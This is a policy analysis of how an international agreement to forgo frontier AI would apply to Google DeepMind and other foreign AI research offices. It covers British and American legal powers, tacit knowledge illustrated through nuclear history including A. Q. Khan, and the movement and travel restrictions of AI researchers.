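Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had negotiated with Google for years to regain some independence through a separate legal structure, possibly one like a nonprofit's. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. If the founders had succeeded, a body in Britain might now decide what DeepMind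 does.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory in Mountain View, California, to form Google DeepMind. The merged company had about 6,000 employees in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. The researchers stayed on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

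In August 2026 Google gathered the leaders of Gemini, its main family of models, in California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View earlier in the year, took over running Google DeepMind day to day. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, and stayed in London.

In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving to Mountain View and the laboratory was becoming less separate from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London and that it would keep its research autonomy. In November, Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that Google planned to buy 6 Pancras Square, one of its London office buildings.

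Under the seat-of-management test, DeepMind was probably British before August and American afterwards, although its ownership had not changed. Hassabis ran the laboratory from London, whereas Kavukcuoglu runs it from Mountain View, where he reports to Google's chief executive.

### The British company

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company the founders registered in 2010, still exists. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 give its turnover as £1,325 million, all of it from other Alphabet companies, for which it does contract research. It has no employees; other Alphabet companies employ the people who do its work, and charged it about £1 billion for staff and related costs that year. Its only equipment was furniture and fittings worth £176,000. It had two directors, neither of them Hassabis, and relied on a written assurance of financial support from Google LLC,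 the main American operating company.

DeepMind Technologies is British under the incorporation test, but American under the headquarters test. It is also British if only the direct owner counts, since DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company, owns all its shares.

If Britain ordered DeepMind Technologies to stop frontier research, the order would bind a company with no staff. Google could end the research contract and have the same people do the same work in the same offices for another Alphabet company. A British ban would therefore have to cover frontier research anywhere in Britain, whichever company carried it out.

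Officials would also need to know how many people in Britain work on frontier models, but there is no public count. The 6,000 people at Google DeepMind include those in California and at smaller offices elsewhere. City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn* reports that Google's main British company had 7,029 employees in 2024, but that number includes people who sell advertising. The government would have to ask Google and then find a way to check the answer.

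According to its accounts, DeepMind Technologies made a pre-tax profit of £231 million in 2024 and recorded a tax charge of £57 million. But its customers are its sister companies, so its profit depends on the fee that Alphabet's companies agree among themselves. If Britain claimed compensation for lost tax, the other parties could argue that Alphabet might have moved most of this profit elsewhere anyway.

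### Where Google trains Gemini

Google wrote in its technical reports on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 that it had trained the models on TPUs, chips of its own design, across several data centres, but it did not say where the data centres were.

The British company's energy use rules out frontier training on its own premises. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, including heating, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number that could have trained GPT-4 in a month or so, draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and current training runs need more.

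Google opened the first data centre of its own in Britain in 2025, as part of a £5 billion investment. Some training could in principle happen there. If Britain gave up hosting frontier training, inspectors would need Google's records of what each group of chips was doing, because a training run spread over several sites might have only one part in Britain.

### What Britain can do

Britain has three relevant bodies of law, and none of them gives ministers a general power to stop frontier research.

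British employment law applies to people who work in Britain, whichever Alphabet company pays them. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would admit the Prospect union to its offices, including King's Cross, because British law now entitles the union to visit staff at work. Employment law governs how Google treats its researchers, but not what they research.

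The Export Control Act 2002 allows British ministers to require a licence for sending technology abroad, including electronically. They may do so to carry out an international obligation, such as a treaty on AI, so Britain could probably add model weights or training code to its control list without a new Act. However, the 2002 Act protects communication in the ordinary course of scientific research unless interference is necessary, and Google would surely argue that this protection covers a message from a London researcher to a colleague in California.

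The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government review, block or undo purchases of companies and assets. It came into force in January 2022, but the government can also review deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. Google bought DeepMind almost seven years before that date, so the Act does not cover the purchase. Alphabet already owns the whole company, so it has no remaining stake to buy that ministers could block.

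The Act also covers assets, including ideas and techniques. The first deal the government blocked under it, in 2022, would have licensed vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. In theory, ministers could review a transfer of technology from London to California in the same way. But DeepMind Technologies works under contract for other Alphabet companies, which receive the benefit of the research as it is done, so there is probably little left to transfer.

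Britain would need a new Act of Parliament to close the laboratory, because a treaty does not change British law by itself. Even testing has relied on consent. Fortune (2025) reported that the government's AI Security Institute examined models from DeepMind and other companies under voluntary agreements.

### What the United States can do

The United States can regulate Google DeepMind through its American parent, Alphabet. Congress can bar Alphabet and every company it controls from an activity anywhere in the world. The embargo on Cuba is a precedent, since it binds foreign subsidiaries of American companies as well as the companies themselves. A similar ban on frontier training would cover DeepMind Technologies, although it is registered in Britain.

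The United States also has authority over technology that originates there. Sending code from Mountain View to London is an export under American law, and the government can require a licence for particular kinds of code. In June 2026 Washington used its powers to temporarily block foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models.

Chips are the third source of American power. Google designs its TPUs mainly in the United States and owns the data centres that contain them. American officials could order the company to stop people in London from using those chips, wherever the chips are. Google could probably comply within hours by closing accounts. A British official who wanted to cut off that access would have to go to King's Cross and rely on the researchers to cooperate.

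### The four cases

Suppose a restrained state promises to end frontier training and research both on its own soil and by any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The table applies this promise to Google DeepMind.

| Restrained state | What must stop | Who can enforce it | What could lawfully move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain only | Frontier work in Britain | Britain | Projects, code and willing staff, to California or another permitted state |
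| United States only | Frontier work throughout Alphabet, including in London | The United States, through Alphabet | Nothing inside Alphabet, but staff who resign could continue at a British company |
| Both | Frontier work throughout Alphabet | Both in London, the United States elsewhere | Nothing inside Alphabet, but staff who resign could go to a third state |
| Neither | Nothing | Nobody | Everything, under ordinary export law |

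If only Britain bans frontier AI development, it can enforce the ban by inspecting offices and fining Google. The ban would also apply to the other American AI companies with offices in London. It would do little to slow Gemini, because the project's leaders are already in California, and so, presumably, are copies of nearly all the code. Britain could use export law to keep technology from leaving, but only technology that Google has not already copied abroad.

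Losing its London researchers would hurt Google, though perhaps less than it would have a few years ago. In Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu credits AI models with speeding up the company's development, and models can do their part of the research as easily in Mountain View as in London.

Britain might also face American retaliation. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has warned it will use tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations it thinks discriminate against American firms. A law that closed an American company's laboratory in London but left its laboratory in California open would invite that complaint. Britain therefore has reason to get a written American commitment not to retaliate before it promises to forgo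 frontier AI.

If the United States alone gave up frontier AI, Alphabet would have to stop developing it everywhere, and the London laboratory would close although Britain had promised nothing. The British government might not accept this. Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, ministers can forbid businesses in Britain to obey certain foreign measures that damage British trade. Margaret Thatcher's government used the Act in 1982, when the United States tried to stop firms abroad from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The government ordered John Brown Engineering and several other firms in Britain, some of them American-owned, to fulfil their contracts. The United States lifted the sanctions within months.

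The precedent is of limited help to DeepMind. The 1980 Act concerns foreign measures that regulate international trade, and an American ban on training might not qualify. More importantly, John Brown had the factory and the workers, while DeepMind's London researchers depend on chips, code and salaries from Google. No British order could make Google's managers in California keep supplying them.

Alphabet could try to sell the laboratory to a British buyer, but a buyer of DeepMind Technologies would get no staff or computers. The company's largest asset at the end of 2024 was £459 million that other Alphabet companies owed it. The buyer would have to hire the researchers one by one and obtain the weights and code from Google, and the United States could forbid Google to transfer them.

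Resigning would be simpler for the researchers. David Silver, a distinguished researcher at DeepMind in London, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital. Unless Britain also restricted frontier research, a company like that could lawfully hire a large part of DeepMind's London staff in a few weeks. It would still need chips, and most of the best ones come from American designers, so the United States could slow the company even without authority over its owners.

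The promise reliably stops the work of both the company and its London laboratory only if Britain and the United States are both restrained. Each government can then also check on the other, since American officials can demand records from Alphabet and British inspectors can visit the offices where the work would take place. A former employee could still move to a state outside the agreement, and both governments would then have to decide how far to pursue their own citizens.

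When neither Britain nor the United States is restrained from developing frontier AI, no work has to stop, and Alphabet can move it for ordinary business reasons. Alphabet did so in August, apparently without needing anyone's permission in Britain.

If DeepMind's leadership keeps moving to California even without an agreement, each year Britain will have less to give up and a weaker claim to compensation in a negotiation. The other parties might therefore prefer to wait. Britain would want the agreement to count the researchers it had on some earlier date, which would require a headcount that nobody outside Google has.

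### Whether DeepMind is British capability

British politicians and journalists have long described DeepMind as a national achievement. In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* (2026), which announced an award for Hassabis, called his career a "true homegrown success story", though by August he was no longer chief executive.

The UK government treats Google DeepMind as a partner. In December 2025 it signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which sets out an intention to work together on science and AI security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed it, no longer exists. Its work has passed to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the culture department and the Cabinet Office.

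Others object that Britain does not own the achievement. In a 2018 essay, *AI Nationalism*, Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the government's AI Safety Institute, raised the possibility of Britain buying DeepMind back from Google. In 2026 the complaint is more about which companies receive public support. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) used freedom-of-information requests to show that Americans own more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund. Some of the money intended to make Britain less dependent has gone to firms whose owners are subject to US authority.

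The same objection applies to counting DeepMind as national capability. A government that believes it already has a world-class laboratory has less reason to pay for an independent one, and a start-up in London has to compete with Google's salaries. But Google also paid to train many of the people who now run independent companies. Ineffable Intelligence might never have existed if Google had not paid researchers to work in London for a decade. DeepMind has probably both helped and hindered British rivals, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

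Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that the government's estimate of a £400 billion gain from AI came from a report commissioned by Google. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, according to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026).

Fear of losing access to foreign models has since become the stronger theme. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* quotes a warning from MPs that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made the argument again in October, after the United States restricted Anthropic's models. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that Britain should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission. He wants the institute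 to build smaller, nationally owned models rather than compete with the frontier companies.

The British government responded with the £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June. It allocates £750 million to a national AI supercomputer and to British chips. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, this includes a £150 million commitment to buy a new generation of chips for running models. The plan is separate from £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and from the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which was launched in April, before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

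Google has pledged to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the whole hardware plan about every three days. The plan may give British companies and hospitals more choice about where they run AI, but it will not produce a replacement for DeepMind. Alwin Magimay of the consultancy PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a country whose best models belong to foreign companies may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

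Britain could keep most of this programme and still promise to forgo frontier AI. It could train smaller national models below a limit like MIRI's, and it could keep its supercomputers if it let inspectors monitor them. The promise would be harder to reconcile with the fear behind the programme, because Britain would be giving up the one frontier laboratory it can claim as partly its own. A British negotiator would therefore probably ask for guaranteed access to foreign models, perhaps including a copy of the weights on British chips. A permitted state worried about the spread of those weights would be reluctant to agree.

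## Research offices abroad and what they would leave behind

Google DeepMind is the largest of several American-owned frontier laboratories in London, and its competitors also have offices in Zurich, Paris, Tokyo, Bengaluru and other cities. Some of these offices help build frontier models, while others mostly sell access to them. A state that promised to forgo frontier AI would have to close the research offices but could probably keep the sales offices.

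### Where the offices are

London probably has more frontier researchers than any other city outside the United States and China. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reported that Google DeepMind employed about 2,000 people in Britain.

OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Those researchers had contributed to its coding assistant Codex and to GPT-5.2, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). By April OpenAI had about 200 people in London, most of them in jobs other than research, and had rented an office for 544 people, as RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reported. Days earlier it had paused its main British data centre project because of energy costs and regulation,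 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*, so for now it is bringing researchers to Britain without the chips they use.

Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April and was taking space for about 800, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). About 60 of them were AI safety researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended and may not know how to train a frontier model. Anthropic calls its Zurich office "research-focused". It has newly rented space there for about 150 desks, according to *Presse* (2026), which relays a report in the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger.

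Anthropic's other offices seem to exist largely for customers. When Anthropic (2025) announced offices in Paris and Munich, it already had offices in Dublin, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru. Singapore is its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, after Sydney (AsiaOne, *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore*, 2026). The Singapore office opened in October alongside a government agreement on AI safety and model evaluation, but Anthropic gave no headcount (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026). In April, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed several research posts only in San Francisco, New York or Seattle, but its fellowships, which train people in research, were also open in London and Ontario.

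Meta's Paris laboratory, which opened in 2015, did much of the work on the first Llama model, released in 2023. Microsoft has had research laboratories in Cambridge, Beijing and Bengaluru for decades, and added an AI office in London in 2024. Google has research teams in Zurich, Paris, Tokyo, Bengaluru and Tel Aviv. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, divides its staff between California and Tel Aviv. These companies rarely publish how many researchers they have in each city, let alone how many work on frontier models.

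Chinese companies also have AI laboratories abroad. ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its models, has laboratories in Singapore and the United States as well as China, and Baidu and Tencent both opened American AI laboratories in the 2010s. If China were a restrained state and Singapore were not, ByteDance's laboratory there would raise the same questions for Singapore as DeepMind does for Britain.

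### What frontier capability consists of

Frontier capability is the ability to train and run models close to the best in the world. Its five components are weights, code, data, access to compute, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and train it further. The code includes the programs that prepare the data, spread the training over thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail. The data include internet text, which anyone can collect, and specially made exercises and graded answers, which companies guard. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting compute may also slow the discovery of better methods, because experiments need compute too.

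An engineer with tacit knowledge can often guess why a training run is going wrong, or whether a method that works in a small model will work in a large one. Many methods are also secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that companies increasingly leave such insights unpublished but probably protect them less well than model weights.

Researchers disagree about how long AI companies' research secrets last. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that information about improvements leaks quickly and that others have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that companies may be able to keep their methods secret, which would slow down everyone trying to catch up. A foreign office matters more if the secrets last, because its staff would then know things that nobody else in the country knows.

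*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates what such methods are worth. Frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, which explains most of the progress at the frontier. Improvements that all developers share cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5. But developers' own methods differ so much that one may need 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

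Researchers who know a leading company's methods could save their host a great deal of compute, though not enough to make up for a shortage of chips. With 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a host running them at full speed could repeat GPT-4's training run in under eight months, or in a little over three weeks if the researchers' methods were ten times as efficient. A run a hundred times larger would take more than six years even with those methods.

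### Lessons from the atomic bomb

The best evidence on tacit knowledge comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) drew on the history of several weapons programmes and interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. If written knowledge were enough, countries with good information about the American bomb should have copied it easily. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project.

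Britain's experience is closer to that of a research office whose parent cuts it off. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, during the war. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British had to leave their written records behind. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. But copying the American bomb took them from 1947 to 1952, again longer than the original, and they had to change the design.

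The scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had not taken part in every stage of making it. None of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. They never found a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

Thirty researchers in a London office probably have similar gaps in their knowledge. They may know one part of a model's training very well but not know how their colleagues in San Francisco keep a large cluster of chips running.

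MacKenzie and Spinardi cautioned that the record cannot show how long the design alone would have taken, because most programmes also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. Britain also had less money than the United States, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. On the other hand, every later programme knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans at first did not.

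A test at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, seems to be a counterexample. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a credible design. But they did not have to build it, and the British had the most trouble with building. Livermore had access to all the documents at Los Alamos when it started in 1952, and its first two bombs still failed, though it had deliberately chosen an untried design.

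Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. Skill also becomes less important as manufacturers build it into equipment. For example, machines now copy DNA in the laboratory, which used to take a technician with "golden hands".

Something similar is happening in AI, and faster. Companies rent out clusters that are already set up for training, much of the software is free, and AI models can write a lot of the rest. An AI researcher can also get the result of a small experiment by the next morning, whereas a bomb designer might wait months for a test. A cut-off office would therefore probably recover its missing skills much sooner than the British bomb team did, provided it had chips.

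### An office cut off overnight

Suppose State A orders the example company to cut off its laboratory in State B overnight. The company closes the researchers' accounts, stops their salaries and offers some of them jobs in A.

The next morning B has the building, the computers on the desks and a few hundred unemployed experts. It almost certainly does not have the weights, code or training data, because the staff worked with them on the company's servers. It has no access to the chips in C. People do take documents, as Fuchs's case shows, but using a copy of the code would break trade secret law in most countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover employees' general knowledge, skill and experience, so the staff may lawfully use those.

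What happens next depends mainly on what B is willing and able to supply. The table gives rough guesses for an office whose staff have worked on most stages of training.

| What B supplies | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Most researchers have left or changed field, and a few have founded start-ups | People whose knowledge of frontier training is out of date |
| Salaries and 1,000 chips | New code and a model about as good as the best of several years earlier | A good research group working on small models |
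| Salaries and tens of thousands of chips | A useful model, well behind the frontier | A company that could approach the frontier if it kept buying chips |

With only 1,000 chips, B would be in much the same position as a well-funded university. Groups without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce frontier systems, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

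To resume frontier work, B would have to find the chips and the money to replace them every few years. The American government would have to at least tolerate B getting them. B would also have to rewrite the code, buy or make new training data, and hire people for whatever stages the office had never handled. It could save time by starting from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

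No frontier company has cut off a large foreign laboratory in this way, but the French company Mistral shows what former staff can do with outside support. Three former employees of the Paris offices of Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in April 2023. They raised €105 million within about two months and released their first model, trained on chips owned by others, in September. By February 2024 they had a model that Mistral ranked second only to GPT-4 among those that developers could pay to use over the internet.

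This is much faster than anything in the nuclear record, and it suggests that the Paris offices had given France more than wages. But the founders chose to leave and could recruit whom they liked, at a time when a good model cost far less to train. More than three years later Mistral has much more money and many more chips, and its models still trail those of the leading American companies.

An ordinary closure leaves less behind. Amazon shut its AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025, after seven years, and the staff had to look for other jobs. The laboratory's best-known software, a tool for training models on networks of linked data, remained available in China, as it did everywhere else, because it was already free to use.

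### Wages, training or capability

Most offices that AI companies open abroad give the host state wages and training, but not the frontier capability of its own that it would like, and the company can withdraw them at any time. If a company closed a sales office in Singapore, for example, Singapore would lose some good jobs but no ability to build models.

The wages and training also disadvantage local companies, including DeepMind's British rivals. *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that American AI companies were taking record amounts of office space while the boom squeezed British start-ups. If the American companies left, some of their employees would join those start-ups.

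The staff of a laboratory such as DeepMind's in London are one of the five components of frontier capability, and the slowest to create. Dennis reports that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Training an AI researcher takes less time, but still years, whereas a government with the money and a willing seller can buy chips in months.

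A small office may depend on very few people. Three former DeepMind researchers set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, and all three left for Meta the following summer. Switzerland still had the office but had lost much of the expertise OpenAI had brought there. An agreement that counted offices would miss this loss. Inspectors would learn more from a list of the people who have worked on large training runs, though companies would be reluctant to share it, partly because recruiters could use it.

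The staff of a closed laboratory would be most valuable in the first year, while their knowledge was current and they were still in touch with one another. If a restrained state closed a laboratory without paying the researchers to stay and do permitted work, a state outside the agreement with plenty of chips could hire most of them together and gain the expertise it lacked, almost ready to use.

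## Researchers who move between countries

Researchers who move to another country take what they remember with them, including which designs failed, which faults appear only in very large training runs and which former colleagues are worth hiring.

An agreement that counted only chips and companies would miss the movement of researchers. Suppose twenty researchers leave the example company's laboratory in State B for a small firm in State E, and their methods make the firm's training ten times as efficient. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP now gives the firm a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. E still has the same chips and companies, so inspectors would find every declared chip in its place.

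### A. Q. Khan

The best-known person to have carried a dangerous technology across a border is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco, a British, German and Dutch venture, enriched uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the rest. They can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

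Khan's job was to strengthen the centrifuges' metal parts. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that within a week Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, though he had no clearance for it, and returned many times with his employer's consent. Security there was relaxed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* mentions a snack shop in the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance who routinely passed through.

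India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Late that year the Almelo plant gave him the designs of its two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, to translate into Dutch, and he had them for 16 days without supervision. According to *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair, all three governments should have agreed before a foreigner saw such designs, under the treaty that governed Urenco. A later Dutch inquiry concluded that Khan had been in a position to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges. *Kernenergie in Nederland* (2005) reported that the Dutch government kept this from parliament for decades.

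Dutch officials had become suspicious of Khan by October 1975 and had him moved to other work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Ruud Lubbers, then economy minister and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*).

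Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge to the G-1, while officials quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006) trace it to another Urenco design, but both trace its successor to the G-2. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and probably North Korea.

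The list of suppliers probably helped Pakistan as much as the blueprints did. Pakistan had started buying parts from Urenco's suppliers even before Khan left, and unlike the British bomb team after 1946, it did not have to learn to make everything itself. A researcher who moves to a state outside an AI agreement would also know whom to buy from, but governments could stop sales of advanced chips more easily because so few companies make them.

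The Netherlands had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and it kept that promise. Pakistan had not joined the treaty. The treaty's inspectors check that no uranium is missing, and Khan took none. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but another court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case.

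### Paying weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that some of its weapons scientists, whose wages had become nearly worthless or stopped, would follow Khan's example. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to pay them for civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programme to find them commercial work. The United States also set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with weapons expertise, under a 1992 law that Scher and colleagues cite.

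Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and published the results in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. This is encouraging, but the survey measured what scientists said they would do, and those who won grants may already have been more attached to Western colleagues.

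American government auditors were more critical in 2007. They examined 97 of the Department of Energy's projects, which had paid about 6,450 people, and found that more than half of those people had not claimed any weapons experience. Institutes in Russia and Ukraine told the auditors that the money helped them recruit younger scientists. The programme, which was meant to keep older weapons experts from misusing their skills, was therefore also helping weapons institutes train new experts.

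Neither evaluation could establish how many scientists would have left without the money. At least one did work abroad. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert from another country's weapons programme had helped Iran with explosives from about 1996 to 2002. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

Money would be less of an obstacle for AI than one might expect, even though the researchers are much better paid. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier work. Paying all 5,000 of them $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, a little over 1 percent of what Google alone may spend on capital projects in 2026. In a LessWrong post defending its draft treaty, MIRI proposes funded placements in safer research, partly because a rogue state that refused to join would then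 have to pay more to recruit researchers. The administrators would need a reliable list of who qualifies, which the Department of Energy evidently lacked. Some researchers would rather build frontier AI even if other work paid more.

### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo (2020), a research group that has since closed, found that 53 percent of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, worked outside the country where they had earned their first degree. But only one in ten of those with an American first degree had left the United States.

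The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions, 87 were still at one six years later, despite political hostility between China and the United States.

Fewer young Chinese researchers now leave China. In a sample of almost 4,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, half started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 20 to 12 percent. About three-fifths of the Chinese graduates stayed in China for further study. The sample covers people who publish, and frontier companies publish less than they used to, so it is only a rough guide to who builds the best models.

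A Hoover Institution study (2026) of DeepSeek, a frontier company, found that more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. China could therefore probably continue frontier work even if no more researchers returned from abroad.

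Senior people still move from American to Chinese companies. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, went to ByteDance in 2025 to lead its Seed team. Yang Zhilin took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot AI in China. Researchers seem to move the other way earlier in their careers, when Chinese students go to American universities and then take jobs nearby.

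### China's limits on travel

China has begun to treat its leading AI researchers somewhat like nuclear scientists. In 2025 officials advised prominent AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 China reportedly restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, after the state planning agency had summoned them from Singapore to Beijing and questioned them about foreign-investment rules (Bloomberg, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026).

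By May, some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad. *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, adds that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. In September, the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips.

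The published law is narrower. Under a regulation in force since 15 September, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar a citizen from leaving who has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could presumably invoke that exception quite often in cases about frontier AI.

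Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulation does not let officials stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The reported approval lists seem to come close to doing that, apparently without any published rule. The July rules on investment abroad also forbid companies to transfer restricted technology indirectly by posting technical staff overseas or training people there (investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026)).

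These measures keep expertise in China for Chinese companies, and they would need little change to support a promise to forgo frontier AI. They also have a drawback that a state making such a promise would share. The Edge Singapore notes that engineers with international ambitions may decide to leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

### The American rule and non-compete clauses

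The United States rarely stops its citizens from travelling, but it does restrict what they may do abroad. In October 2022 the export-control agency BIS prohibited "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips at factories in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies. The rule applies even if the person handles no American product, so an American engineer may need a licence to repair a Dutch machine in Wuhan. Deemed-export rules, by contrast, limit what foreigners may learn inside the United States.

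Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. Dozens of senior executives at Chinese chip companies were American citizens and had to consider whether to quit. A year later BIS exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to Americans employed by Chinese firms.

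A similar rule for frontier AI would bar a restrained state's nationals and residents from working on frontier training anywhere without a licence. It would be harder to enforce than the 2022 rule, because China has few advanced chip factories and their locations are well known, while an AI researcher can contribute to a training run from a laptop in a hotel.

Some AI companies use non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after leaving. British courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some of its London staff not to work for up to a year. Chinese law allows the clauses to last up to two years, with compensation, while California does not enforce them. They are a poor substitute for law in an international agreement because they expire and the company can waive them at any time, including when it wants to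 move an employee to its own laboratory in a permitted state.

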